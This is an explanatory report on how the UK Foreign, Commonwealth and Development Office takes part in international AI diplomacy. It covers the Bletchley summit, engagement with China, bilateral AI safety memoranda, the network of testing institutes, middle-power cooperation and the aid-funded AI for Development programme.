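# The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and international AI diplomacy

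## What does the Foreign Office do on AI, and who else decides?

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), usually called the Foreign Office, is the United Kingdom's foreign ministry. It runs the country's embassies and consulates, negotiates with other governments and represents Britain at the United Nations through missions in New York and Geneva. Since September 2020, when the government merged the Foreign and Commonwealth Office with the Department for International Development, it has also managed most of Britain's overseas aid. In February 2025 the government announced that it would cut official development assistance (ODA), meaning government aid that meets the international definition, from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent by 2027.

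AI became a regular subject of summit diplomacy in 2023, as governments began to worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The FCDO negotiates on AI at the UN and elsewhere, manages partnerships with other countries, and funds AI research in Africa and Asia from the aid budget. It does not test AI models or regulate AI companies. Other parts of government lead on AI policy, so foreign governments can discuss AI with several British offices.

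Five people have led the Foreign Office since the start of 2023. James Cleverly, appointed in September 2022, was Foreign Secretary during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. The former prime minister David Cameron replaced him on 13 November. David Lammy followed in July 2024, after Labour won the general election, and Yvette Cooper in September 2025. When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, he moved Cooper to health and made Ed Miliband Foreign Secretary. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists both moves, and Markson (2026), in *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet*, reported Miliband's appointment on 20 July. None of Miliband's four predecessors lasted fifteen months, which is a short time to develop a policy. His most senior official is Lindy Cameron, a former head of the National Cyber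 Security Centre, who appeared with him before the Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 November (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

### Who makes AI policy

Prime ministers have taken a close personal interest in AI since 2023, starting with Rishi Sunak. When he later took a job with the AI company Anthropic, the committee that vetted former ministers' appointments described him in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* as the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (the technology department), which he created in February 2023, handled everyday AI policy. It also housed the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

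Burnham ended this arrangement by scrapping the technology department and the post of technology secretary, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported. The department's science and technology work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds. Some of its digital work, including digital inclusion and skills, went to the culture department, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, and now attends Cabinet.

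Responsibility for AI strategy also moved to the centre of government. On 24 July 2026 Burnham launched an AI Taskforce, chaired by the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, with Narayan in charge of its work. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the Taskforce's fundamental purpose as "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI". Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also took over responsibility for AISI. The Foreign Office, which before July 2026 worked on AI with another department of roughly equal rank, now works with the Prime Minister's own staff.

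Narayan's post covers both AI regulation and international matters. When the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked about AI regulation in September 2026, Narayan (2026) replied on Cabinet Office letterhead. On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the Prime Minister had made AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and that AISI would take "a significant role" in work on technical standards.

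AISI has the strongest claim to be the source of Britain's standing abroad on AI. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) call it the "anchor" of British leadership in international conversations on AI governance. They point out that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and that it brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments. They do not mention the Foreign Office. The omission proves little in a short opinion piece aimed at a new prime minister, but it is consistent with the expertise being at AISI. Other governments want AISI's test results and its access to the companies, and an embassy can arrange a meeting but cannot supply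 either.

The newest body is a Cabinet committee on AI. Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026 at the Liaison Committee, where Commons select committee chairs question the Prime Minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes its job as unlocking the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". Cabinet committee decisions bind every department. According to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees*, the Prime Minister decides the committees' membership and terms of reference.

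It is unclear whether the Foreign Secretary has a seat on the committee. Downing Street named only the chair, Burnham himself, and the Cabinet Office's list of 23 September predates the announcement. The nearest precedent suggests Miliband may not have one. Keir Starmer's government had a Digital and Technology Committee, which replaced an earlier science committee in November 2025, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* for May 2026 lists its four members as the Prime Minister, the Chancellor, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The Foreign Secretary could attend only by invitation, but did sit on the National Security Council, whose remit covers foreign policy, economic security and "global issues", and so could discuss AI there. The case for a permanent seat is stronger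 this time because one of the government's main AI aims for 2027 is an international agreement, the Manchester Compact on AI safety.

In the exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credited his policy to AISI, the AI companies and "conversations with other leaders". He had just received a letter from AISI warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The weekend before, he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He did not list the Foreign Office as a source, but it may well have contributed, since diplomats normally prepare a prime minister's talks with other leaders.

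### How the ministry has described its own job

In March 2023 the FCDO and the technology department jointly published the UK's International Technology Strategy. It covered technology in general, with AI as one of five priorities alongside quantum technologies, engineering biology, semiconductors and future telecoms. It promised more technology expertise in British posts overseas and more technology envoys, who are senior representatives dealing with companies and officials in a country or region. The FCDO already had one envoy in San Francisco, covering the United States. Embassies also have technology attachés and science officers, who follow the subject locally and make introductions. The strategy gave the Foreign Office a network to run, but the Foreign Office shared the policy with the technology department from the start.

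In *Foreign Secretary Speech*, delivered in Singapore in July 2025, Lammy said he was bringing AI "to the centre of the FCDO's policy machine". He mentioned the Bletchley summit and AISI with pride, but most of the speech was about AI as a tool for diplomats. He argued that the ministry's working methods had changed little in half a century, and that briefings, memos and long debates over drafting were too slow. He asked his audience to imagine an AI unit inside a foreign ministry that could track military movements, energy flows and online narratives, model how a crisis in one region would spread to others, and test the ministry's own policies for weak points before an adversary found them.

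As evidence that this was practical, he said that American defence research projects already simulated political developments and that Singapore's trade ministry used predictive analytics to spot risks to supply chains. He called for partners to share tools and align standards, since no country outside the United States and China could build everything alone. He cited £290 million for reforming the department but did not say how much would go on AI. He left the post less than two months later.

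The ministry has since described its own use of AI to Parliament in much more modest terms. Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025) reproduces a written answer from that September, in which the minister Seema Malhotra listed translation, document classification and data analysis to support policy and consular teams. A programme called FCDO.ai coordinated the work, and the ministry was taking part in a cross-government pilot of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) records Malhotra saying that by April 2026 staff routinely used AI for administration, research and putting information into standard templates, but not to draft policy advice or legislation. Neither answer describes anything like Lammy's crisis-modelling unit, although a ministry would have good reasons not to describe one in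 public.

The minister Uma Kumaran said on 2 December 2026 that the Foreign Office did not make Chinese open-weight generative models (models that anyone can download and run) available to staff on its cloud platforms (UK Parliament, *China*, 2026). The question was whether the department used any open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Her answer was narrower, because it did not cover suppliers who might build such a model into a product that the department buys.

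The FCDO has also paid for a pilot of AI research tools, reported in *Exploring the Utility of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Tools* (Avis, 2026). Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy, a research service that produces quick evidence summaries for officials with a decision to make, tried general chatbots, research assistants and systematic review software across nineteen of its outputs and assessed their effectiveness, efficiency and ethics. The tools showed promise in the early stages of research but were of limited use on complex questions with many parts, the kind diplomats and aid officials tend to ask. The sample was small and came from a single service, and models improved so quickly in 2026 that the study, published in July, may already understate what they can do.

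By then the ministry had new priorities, which Cooper sent to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 23 March 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Foreign Secretary relating to Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) summarises her letter. The six headings were security, growth and resilience, migration, development and climate, women and girls, and agile alliances, with none for AI. The summary mentions technology as a force that is "transforming our lives", a means of threatening women, and the digital tools that staff need. Eight months after Lammy had promised to put AI at the centre, his successor was not presenting it as one of the Foreign Office's main purposes, although AI work could fit under several of the headings, especially security and alliances, and any short list of priorities leaves things out.

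### An answer about superintelligence

In a written exchange from September 2026, for example, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative peer, asked what discussions the government was holding with other governments about "an international regulatory approach" to the dangers of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The FCDO replied on 28 September through Lord Wood of Anfield. The text is in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reference HL3440.

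Lord Wood's six-sentence reply began with AI's potential and risks, then described how Britain regulates AI at home, through existing regulators at the point of use. He said that the UK worked closely with partners around the world. He gave specifics only at the end, saying that AISI shares information about frontier models with its counterparts abroad, especially where it concerns national security, and that the UK chairs an international network of bodies that work on measuring and evaluating AI. He named no talks on regulation and did not use the word "superintelligent".

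The reply does not establish that no talks were taking place, or that British diplomats were idle. Peers put their questions to the government as a whole, and the government picks a department to answer, so it was natural enough for the Foreign Office to cite AISI. Diplomats also keep many conversations private. Lord Goldsmith assumed in his question that the world needs an international regulatory approach, and a minister who did not want to agree or disagree could avoid doing so by talking about cooperation in general.

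It does suggest that in September 2026 the government had no negotiation on superintelligence it wanted to announce. The government treated superintelligence as a foreign affairs matter when it chose who should reply, but the concrete work it could point to was largely technical, and AISI by then answered to the Prime Minister's office. The change of position came from Downing Street nine weeks later, when Burnham called for urgent international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

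A second exchange, in the House of Commons, is harder to discount because the question was addressed to the Foreign Secretary by name. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked which aspects of AI security the government would prioritise during the G20 presidency, and whether they would include the security of AI models, AI-assisted cyber attacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. The minister Chris Elmore answered on 27 November (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He addressed none of the three topics, referred her to what the Prime Minister had said at the UN General Assembly, and promised full details after the G20 summit in Miami. Elmore may have known more than he wrote, since ministers are rarely willing to announce policy before a prime minister does. Three days later Burnham set out his four principles for AI safety to the Liaison Committee, and his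 office said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting.

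## How did Britain use the Bletchley summit to build AI partnerships?

Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. It met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union issued a joint declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The next day, leading AI companies and a smaller group of governments agreed that governments would help test new models. Britain continued this work on testing through several of its later agreements with individual countries.

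### Organising the summit

Sunak chose two people to prepare the summit. Matt Clifford had co-founded the investment firm Entrepreneur First and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder. Jonathan Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had also been Britain's G7 and G20 "sherpa", the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit. Edgar reported in *UK Government Adds Industry Leaders for Inaugural AI Safety Summit* that they worked from the technology department, though their title was Prime Minister's Representative. Black gave the department its own experienced summit negotiator.

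The Foreign Office appears to have published little about its part. Cleverly, as Foreign Secretary, publicly supported the summit from the start and later made the government's case for inviting China. However, the Prime Minister's representatives, not Cleverly, handled the talks with China and other countries about exactly how they would take part, according to *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023). Embassies probably passed on invitations and reported the replies, as they do for most summits. The ministry's most distinct contribution was the aid-funded AI for Development programme, which it launched at Bletchley.

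The organisers limited the guest list to just over a hundred people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He thought the event was a very good idea and mostly well run, but more of a conference than a summit. The guests politely disagreed about the basic problem. Some feared human extinction, while others, including a team from Meta, thought the dangers were exaggerated. Martin sided with those in between, who saw a series of separate, manageable security problems. He also warned that countries such as Nigeria and Brazil would not accept rules that came out of an Anglo-American discussion.

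### The argument over China

Sunak originally said that the summit was for "like-minded" countries. On 19 September 2023 the government confirmed that it had invited China, and Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. The announcement came at an awkward time, because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The researcher said he was innocent, and the prosecution later collapsed. Cleverly had visited China at the end of August, the first Foreign Secretary to do so in five years. Hughes does not say whether Cleverly discussed the summit there.

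Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider China's invitation and work with Britain's allies, not with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Her objection had some support in the government's own policy. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a comment from the London foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, noted that official strategy called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and that Britain had shut the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network. Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that a serious AI strategy had at least to try to engage all the leading AI powers.

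Truss and Sunak disagreed about the summit's purpose. China's presence was a drawback if the summit was meant for sharing sensitive knowledge or defending democratic values. But if the aim was to reduce dangers that cross borders, excluding China meant leaving out a country that was building the systems. Martin gave another reason to invite China, which was that keeping it away would do nothing to slow its AI development. This is a persuasive reason for the invitation, but getting China to attend is much easier than getting it to change what it does.

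Experts interviewed in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) disagreed about what would follow. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security said that American diplomats often complained that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while on bad terms.

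For weeks, Britain was not sure that China would send anyone to the summit. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The next day Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which Chatham House paraphrased as opposing "barriers and unilateral coercive measures". Two days before the summit, China had accepted the invitation but could still withdraw. Several G7 leaders were staying away, so a Chinese withdrawal would have badly weakened Sunak's claim to have gathered the world's AI powers.

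China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who shared the opening stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had a right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to American chip controls.

### What the countries agreed

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or by accident. They said they would build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and base policies on them, while accepting that national rules could differ. They also supported a network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration created no legal duties and no body to check that signatories kept their commitments, and Martin called it thin on detail. The signatories were 28 countries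 and the European Union, which Henshall counted as 29 countries.

Published accounts disagree on whether Britain excluded China from the whole second day or only from certain sessions. The official record of the session on testing lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, along with the main AI companies, but not China. Martin's description of this group as a "western subset" of the signatories is a little loose, since it includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The list does not show whether Chinese officials attended anything else that day, or whether Beijing had agreed to the limit beforehand. Such an agreement is plausible, since the form of China's participation was under negotiation in September.

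The arrangement gave both sides of the British argument something. China signed up to the general principles, as Cleverly had wanted, and Britain and its allies discussed the practical work of testing models, as Truss would have preferred.

### Contact with Beijing since the summit

Lammy visited Beijing and Shanghai as Foreign Secretary in October 2024. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged him to raise AI safety as one of the few subjects on which British and Chinese security interests matched. Neither government wanted AI systems to help terrorists with biological weapons or to deceive their developers. Singer said Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised the Bletchley summit and had called for measures against loss of human control over AI.

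He took three proposals from a joint statement by Western and Chinese scientists: agreements on what to do in an AI emergency, a framework to stop the development of models above a certain level of risk, and independent research on how to verify safety tests. He also warned that technical exchanges could improve China's AI if Britain handled them carelessly. His article came out as the visit began, so it shows what Lammy could have proposed rather than what he actually proposed.

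Keir Starmer and Xi Jinping agreed in January 2026 to develop a long-term strategic partnership, and Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper went to China for three days that June. In Beijing she held the annual strategic dialogue with the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and met Vice President Han Zheng. *Han Zheng Meets with UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026), the Chinese government's account as published by its embassy in Sierra Leone, reports that she listed AI among the two countries' common interests, along with trade, investment and climate change.

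On 3 June she travelled to Shenzhen, home to Huawei and Tencent. No British foreign secretary had visited south China for twenty years. She told a business audience that growing cooperation on technology and AI was one of the main reasons for her visit, according to *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* (Birbeck, 2026). She also met the city's Communist Party secretary, Jin Lei. *靳磊与英国外交大臣库珀一行会谈* (Lin, 2026), in the *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily*, reports that she said she looked forward to discussing how to steer future development while AI was changing so fast.

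All three accounts come from Chinese state or party media, which had reason to stress cooperation and commerce. The British press release, *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* (Rawat, 2026), presented the trip as a way to strengthen UK security. Neither Lin's report nor the Chinese government's account records any agreement on AI safety. Cooper put AI on the agenda, but the evidence is of general talks and trade promotion rather than the joint testing that Britain does with its allies.

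Participants in a discussion summarised by Aspen Digital suggested that the UK go further and seek "common cause" with China on AI safety, since it could not outcompete China in developing the technology.

### What is in a bilateral AI safety agreement?

The model for Britain's agreements with its allies is its memorandum of understanding with the United States, a written statement of intentions without legal force. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, and Raimondo signed it on 1 April 2024. The two countries' AI safety institutes, both announced around the time of the Bletchley summit, carry it out. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum and describes it as a more detailed basis for goals the two countries had already announced.

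In a written statement published by UK Parliament (2024), Donelan said the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, computing infrastructure and procedures. They planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and work together on technical safety research. They also planned to share information, within the limits of national law and their contracts with companies, and to look into exchanging staff.

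The institutes soon went beyond the single test that Donelan had promised. In November and December 2024 they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. Such tests depend on the companies as much as on the two governments, because the companies must give testers access to unreleased models, and the memorandum could not compel them to do so.

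Britain's other agreements vary in who signed them and how much they have to do with safety.

| Partner and date | Who agreed it | Who carries it out | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2024 | Donelan and Raimondo | The two AI safety institutes | Joint tests, shared methods and information, possible staff exchanges |
| Canada, May 2024 | Donelan and Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne | The UK institute and the Canadian one, which opened that November | Testing expertise, secondments, joint research |
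| India, July 2024 | The two governments; Lammy announced it in Delhi | Several ministries, coordinated by the national security advisers | AI as one of seven technologies, with chips, telecoms and critical minerals among the others |
| Singapore, November 2024 | Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo | The two AI safety institutes | Safety research, testing, shared information |
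| Australia, May 2026 | The two governments, at a ministerial meeting in Canberra | The two institutes | Information on frontier capabilities, good practice in evaluation, research findings |
| Ukraine, August 2026 | The two governments | Defence bodies, industry and universities | Military AI |

The agreements with Canada and Singapore closely resemble the American one, and technology ministers signed all three. The Australian memorandum has the same core, but the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* puts more weight on cyber security, where AI capabilities had been rising fast.

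Unlike the other agreements, the Technology Security Initiative with India is mainly about supply chains, investment and economic security, and AI safety is a small part of it. The Foreign Office was also most visible in this agreement, since Lammy announced it on an early trip as Foreign Secretary. In October 2025 the two governments added a joint centre for AI. When Cooper went on from China to India in June 2026, the funding in her department's press release was £1.2 million of Indian money for a satellite campus of a supply chain observatory at the Indian Institute of Technology in Dhanbad, with the University of Cambridge.

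The UK government's *Joint declaration of intent* with Ukraine is about making weapons and armed forces more effective. It provides for developing models jointly, sharing data and computing power securely, and testing AI-enabled equipment against problems the two militaries have agreed on. It also includes assurance, meaning checks that a system performs as intended, but for systems the partners themselves want to use in war.

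### Dealing with Washington since 2025

In September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed a much broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025), an analysis for the business group BritishAmerican Business, describes it as a pact on fast-growing technologies such as AI, quantum and nuclear. The deal kept the two institutes working together on standards and measurement for AI models. Large parts of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* covered nuclear reactors, fuels and fusion rather than AI.

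The government presented the deal chiefly as a source of investment. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* promised an AI growth zone in north-east England that could create more than 5,000 jobs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that the promised jobs and investment had still not arrived by July 2026, and that industrial electricity cost three times as much in Britain as in the United States.

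By then the deal had stalled. The Trump administration suspended work on it in December 2025 because of disagreements over wider trade terms, which it could do without breaking any law because the memorandum was non-binding. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) said in July that the deal was still reportedly "on ice". Britain had kept its digital services tax despite American pressure, and in June 2026 it banned under-16s from social media, which drew a warning from the US Embassy. The same comment cited Washington's temporary limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and concluded that a strategy based only on closeness to the United States looked less and less sensible.

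In September 2026 Andy Burnham nevertheless announced another one-to-one arrangement with Washington, an AI defence partnership that the two countries were developing to protect critical national infrastructure. He was giving his first speech to the UN General Assembly. Stan (2026) reported in *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* that he gave no further details. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

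Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) named the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office as the bodies involved. They are to work on systems that the two countries' forces can use together, for example to monitor sea lanes and airspace. The government had published no timetable, budget or list of projects. The Foreign Office was not among the bodies named, although its diplomats may well have helped arrange the announcement around Burnham's first meeting with Trump. Three weeks later, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) objected in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government was pressing ahead with military AI without enough safeguards.

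### The network of institutes and the "middle powers"

Britain also works with its allies through a network of AI institutes. Governments agreed on the idea in Seoul in May 2024 and held the first meeting in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint tests, partly to find out how results change when a model works in different languages or carries out tasks by itself as an agent. The United States chaired the network at first. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

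The new name left out the word "safety" and described technical work that the Trump administration could support. This has probably helped keep the United States in the network, but the name also reflects the network's limits. The members, which do not include China, can agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, but they have no power to decide what a company must do when a test finds one.

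In April 2026, three months before Burnham abolished her post, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, proposed working more with "middle powers", countries that have real influence but cannot compete with the United States or China. She named France, Germany and Canada. According to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, she said many countries wanted to learn from AISI, which had just found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Britain would publish good practice for evaluating models at a meeting of the institutes in July. In a speech reported by RUSI, a London defence think tank, she added that Britain should keep its "deep, close and enduring relationship with the US".

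Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, said that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Its *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), published in March, was much more pessimistic. It said that the politics and economics of AI made international coordination "close to impossible", because the United States and China put national advantage first while middle powers struggled with a growing gap in capacity. It advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis that might change minds. The two positions are compatible, since a few countries can cooperate usefully even if they cannot constrain the leading developers.

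Much evidence also shows that middle powers find it hard to act together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* discusses Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the European Union followed in June 2026, after France had initially opposed joining. Brookings argues that even governments that had grown suspicious of Washington joined an American framework because they had not built their own.

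RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* says that Britain and Canada have both often failed to put their strengths to practical use and are too small to manage alone. It recommends that they combine expertise, resources and standards. But governments also want to protect their own industries. The Bennett School (2026) describes Britain's Sovereign AI unit as, in effect, a venture capital firm, whose investment in Isomorphic Labs is meant to build a national advantage in drug design. Chatham House's July comment proposed that the same fund back European and Commonwealth partners on open-source projects that no single ally could afford, which would mean spending some British money to build advantages for other countries.

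The plan also has to compete with the government's other foreign policy goals. Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026), in *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, see new value in Britain's position as a "strategic middle power" while the United States and China are rivals, but say the country must stop trying to do too much.

Middle-power cooperation looks most promising in testing, where Britain has expertise that others want and the institutes already have ties. It can do little about access to the most advanced models, which American companies control, and it cannot produce global limits on AI without the two leading powers. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on protections against loss of control over AI, but needed the support of both the United States and China.

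## What does the AI for Development programme pay for, and does it work?

Most of the countries that test AI models with Britain are rich. In poorer countries, the FCDO works on AI mainly as an aid donor, through AI for Development (AI4D). It funds the programme jointly with Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that supports research in developing countries. AI4D pays for university laboratories, policy research, datasets and new products, at first in Africa and now in Asia too. The FCDO has committed £53 million to the current phase, which runs until March 2029.

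### Canadian origins and British money

IDRC began the work in 2020, when it and Sida, Sweden's aid agency, launched AI4D Africa, a five-year programme worth CAD 20 million. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* lists three policy research hubs, three laboratories at public universities and nearly 100 local innovations among the results.

Britain joined the AI for Development programme at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) announced an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, with support from Google and Microsoft. The British goals included at least eight university laboratories, sound AI rules in at least ten countries, and AI that works in 46 African languages spoken by 700 million people. In 2024 Britain and Canada announced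 another £20 million to extend the programme to poorer countries in the Indo-Pacific, according to the AI4D website.

The two governments have published several totals that seem to conflict, mostly because they count different funders. The Canadian figures for 2023 come from IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023), and the exact British figures come from the FCDO's annual review, *AI for Development* (2025).

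| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £80 million (CAD 130 million) | The whole Bletchley collaboration, with all its funders |
| £38 million | The UK contribution announced at Bletchley |
| Nearly CAD 70 million | The FCDO's partnership with IDRC as announced at Bletchley, including CAD 11.2 million from IDRC |
| £58 million | The £38 million plus the £20 million announced with Canada in 2024 |
| More than CAD 100 million | The partnership with IDRC after its extension to Asia |
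| £63.6 million | The same partnership in the FCDO's accounts: £53 million from the FCDO and £10.6 million from IDRC |

The £58 million is a joint sum, not the British share alone. It most likely exceeds the FCDO's £53 million because Canada supplied about £5 million of it in 2024.

By April 2025, a year into the new phase, the FCDO had paid out £6.46 million, about 12 percent of the phase's budget. To spend the rest on time, it would have to pay out nearly twice as much in each of the four remaining years, while its overall aid budget falls.

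### How the money reaches researchers

The FCDO pays IDRC, which designs the projects, checks applicants' finances and makes grants to universities, think tanks and research networks. Some recipients pass on smaller grants to local teams. The FCDO does not choose most of the projects, but one senior official from each funder sits on the executive committee that approves budgets and plans. A larger management group meets every quarter. In the first year, 86 percent of the FCDO's money went on research and dissemination, 4.9 percent on running the programme and 9.1 percent on indirect costs.

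The laboratories train students and do research in several disciplines. In its review, the FCDO counted twelve in eleven African countries, ten of them with British funding, although the ones in Nigeria and Ethiopia had not yet opened. Six months later the government announced a new laboratory in Cape Town and called it the twelfth. Either the Nigerian or the Ethiopian laboratory was still not open, or officials had changed how they counted. In both cases, the programme had passed the Bletchley target of eight.

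AI4D also supports policy hubs in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa, which advise governments in their regions. The Asia AI4D Observatory, a similar body, opened in February 2026 with three years of support, according to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*. AI4D and the Gates Foundation together put £8 million into a hub that builds text and speech data in African languages for AI systems. Computing power has been harder to arrange. The American aid agency USAID had agreed to share the cost of a new computing scheme before the US government dismantled the agency in 2025.

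The programme pays to expand tools that have already shown promise. The main example is PROMPTS, from the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health, which sorts messages from pregnant women and new mothers so that staff can answer urgent ones first. IDRC was preparing to help take it to other countries.

### A laboratory in Ghana

With a grant from the programme, researchers at the Responsible AI Lab (RAIL) at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, in Kumasi, created three datasets in the year to March 2025. One contains recordings of people from across Ghana reading the same three English scripts, so that developers can study differences in accent without differences in wording. Another consists of labelled photographs of diseased crop leaves, and the third records how crops grow under solar panels. Users downloaded RAIL's datasets 513 times, against a target of 400. That is a respectable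 number for specialist data, though a download does not mean that anyone has built a working product.

Seventeen researchers at the laboratory are working on devices for disabled people, including a wheelchair that uses AI and aids for people with impaired sight or hearing. Elsewhere in the university, a team in one of AI4D's health networks trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats. The model classified wingbeats correctly 92 percent of the time, which could help health workers find the species that carry disease. The team has not yet shown that this reduces infections.

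RAIL's principal investigator contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy, and the FCDO's office in Ghana pays the laboratory separately for more policy work. IDRC gave RAIL a further grant to coordinate the other AI4D laboratories. RAIL has also worked with Google and received €1.03 million from the French Embassy. The FCDO cites the French grant as a sign of value for money. The grant does suggest that other donors trust the laboratory, but it also comes from a foreign government, so it is weak evidence that RAIL could survive without such funding.

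The newer laboratory, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in Cape Town, is the first in the network to specialise in policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025). The University of Cape Town runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation. Their early work includes meeting community groups to compile a register of how AI harms women and girls, according to the center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026). This is a much broader idea of AI safety than the one AISI tests for. Narayan, then in the technology department, spoke for the government when it announced the hub, although the Foreign Office provided the money.

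### What the first review found

The FCDO scored the programme's first year A+, which means that it did moderately better than expected.

| April 2024 to March 2025 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers taking part in research | 20 | 66 |
| New policies or regulations that drew on AI4D research | 11 | 11 |
| Working papers and conference papers | 10 | 19 |
| New or updated datasets | 3 | 6 |
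| Laboratories and networks | 25 | 28 |
| Graduate students supported | 10 | 19 |
| Health innovations | 47 | 57 |
| People reached by AI4D products | 1,100 | 1,100 |

These are good results for a programme that was still setting up, but most of them measure activity. The targets were also too easy, and the reviewers recommended more realistic ones. The FCDO's own programme lead and manager led the review, and a colleague who runs their team's wider portfolio checked it. The reviewers gave the expansion of proven products no weight in the score because they expected no expansion in the first year.

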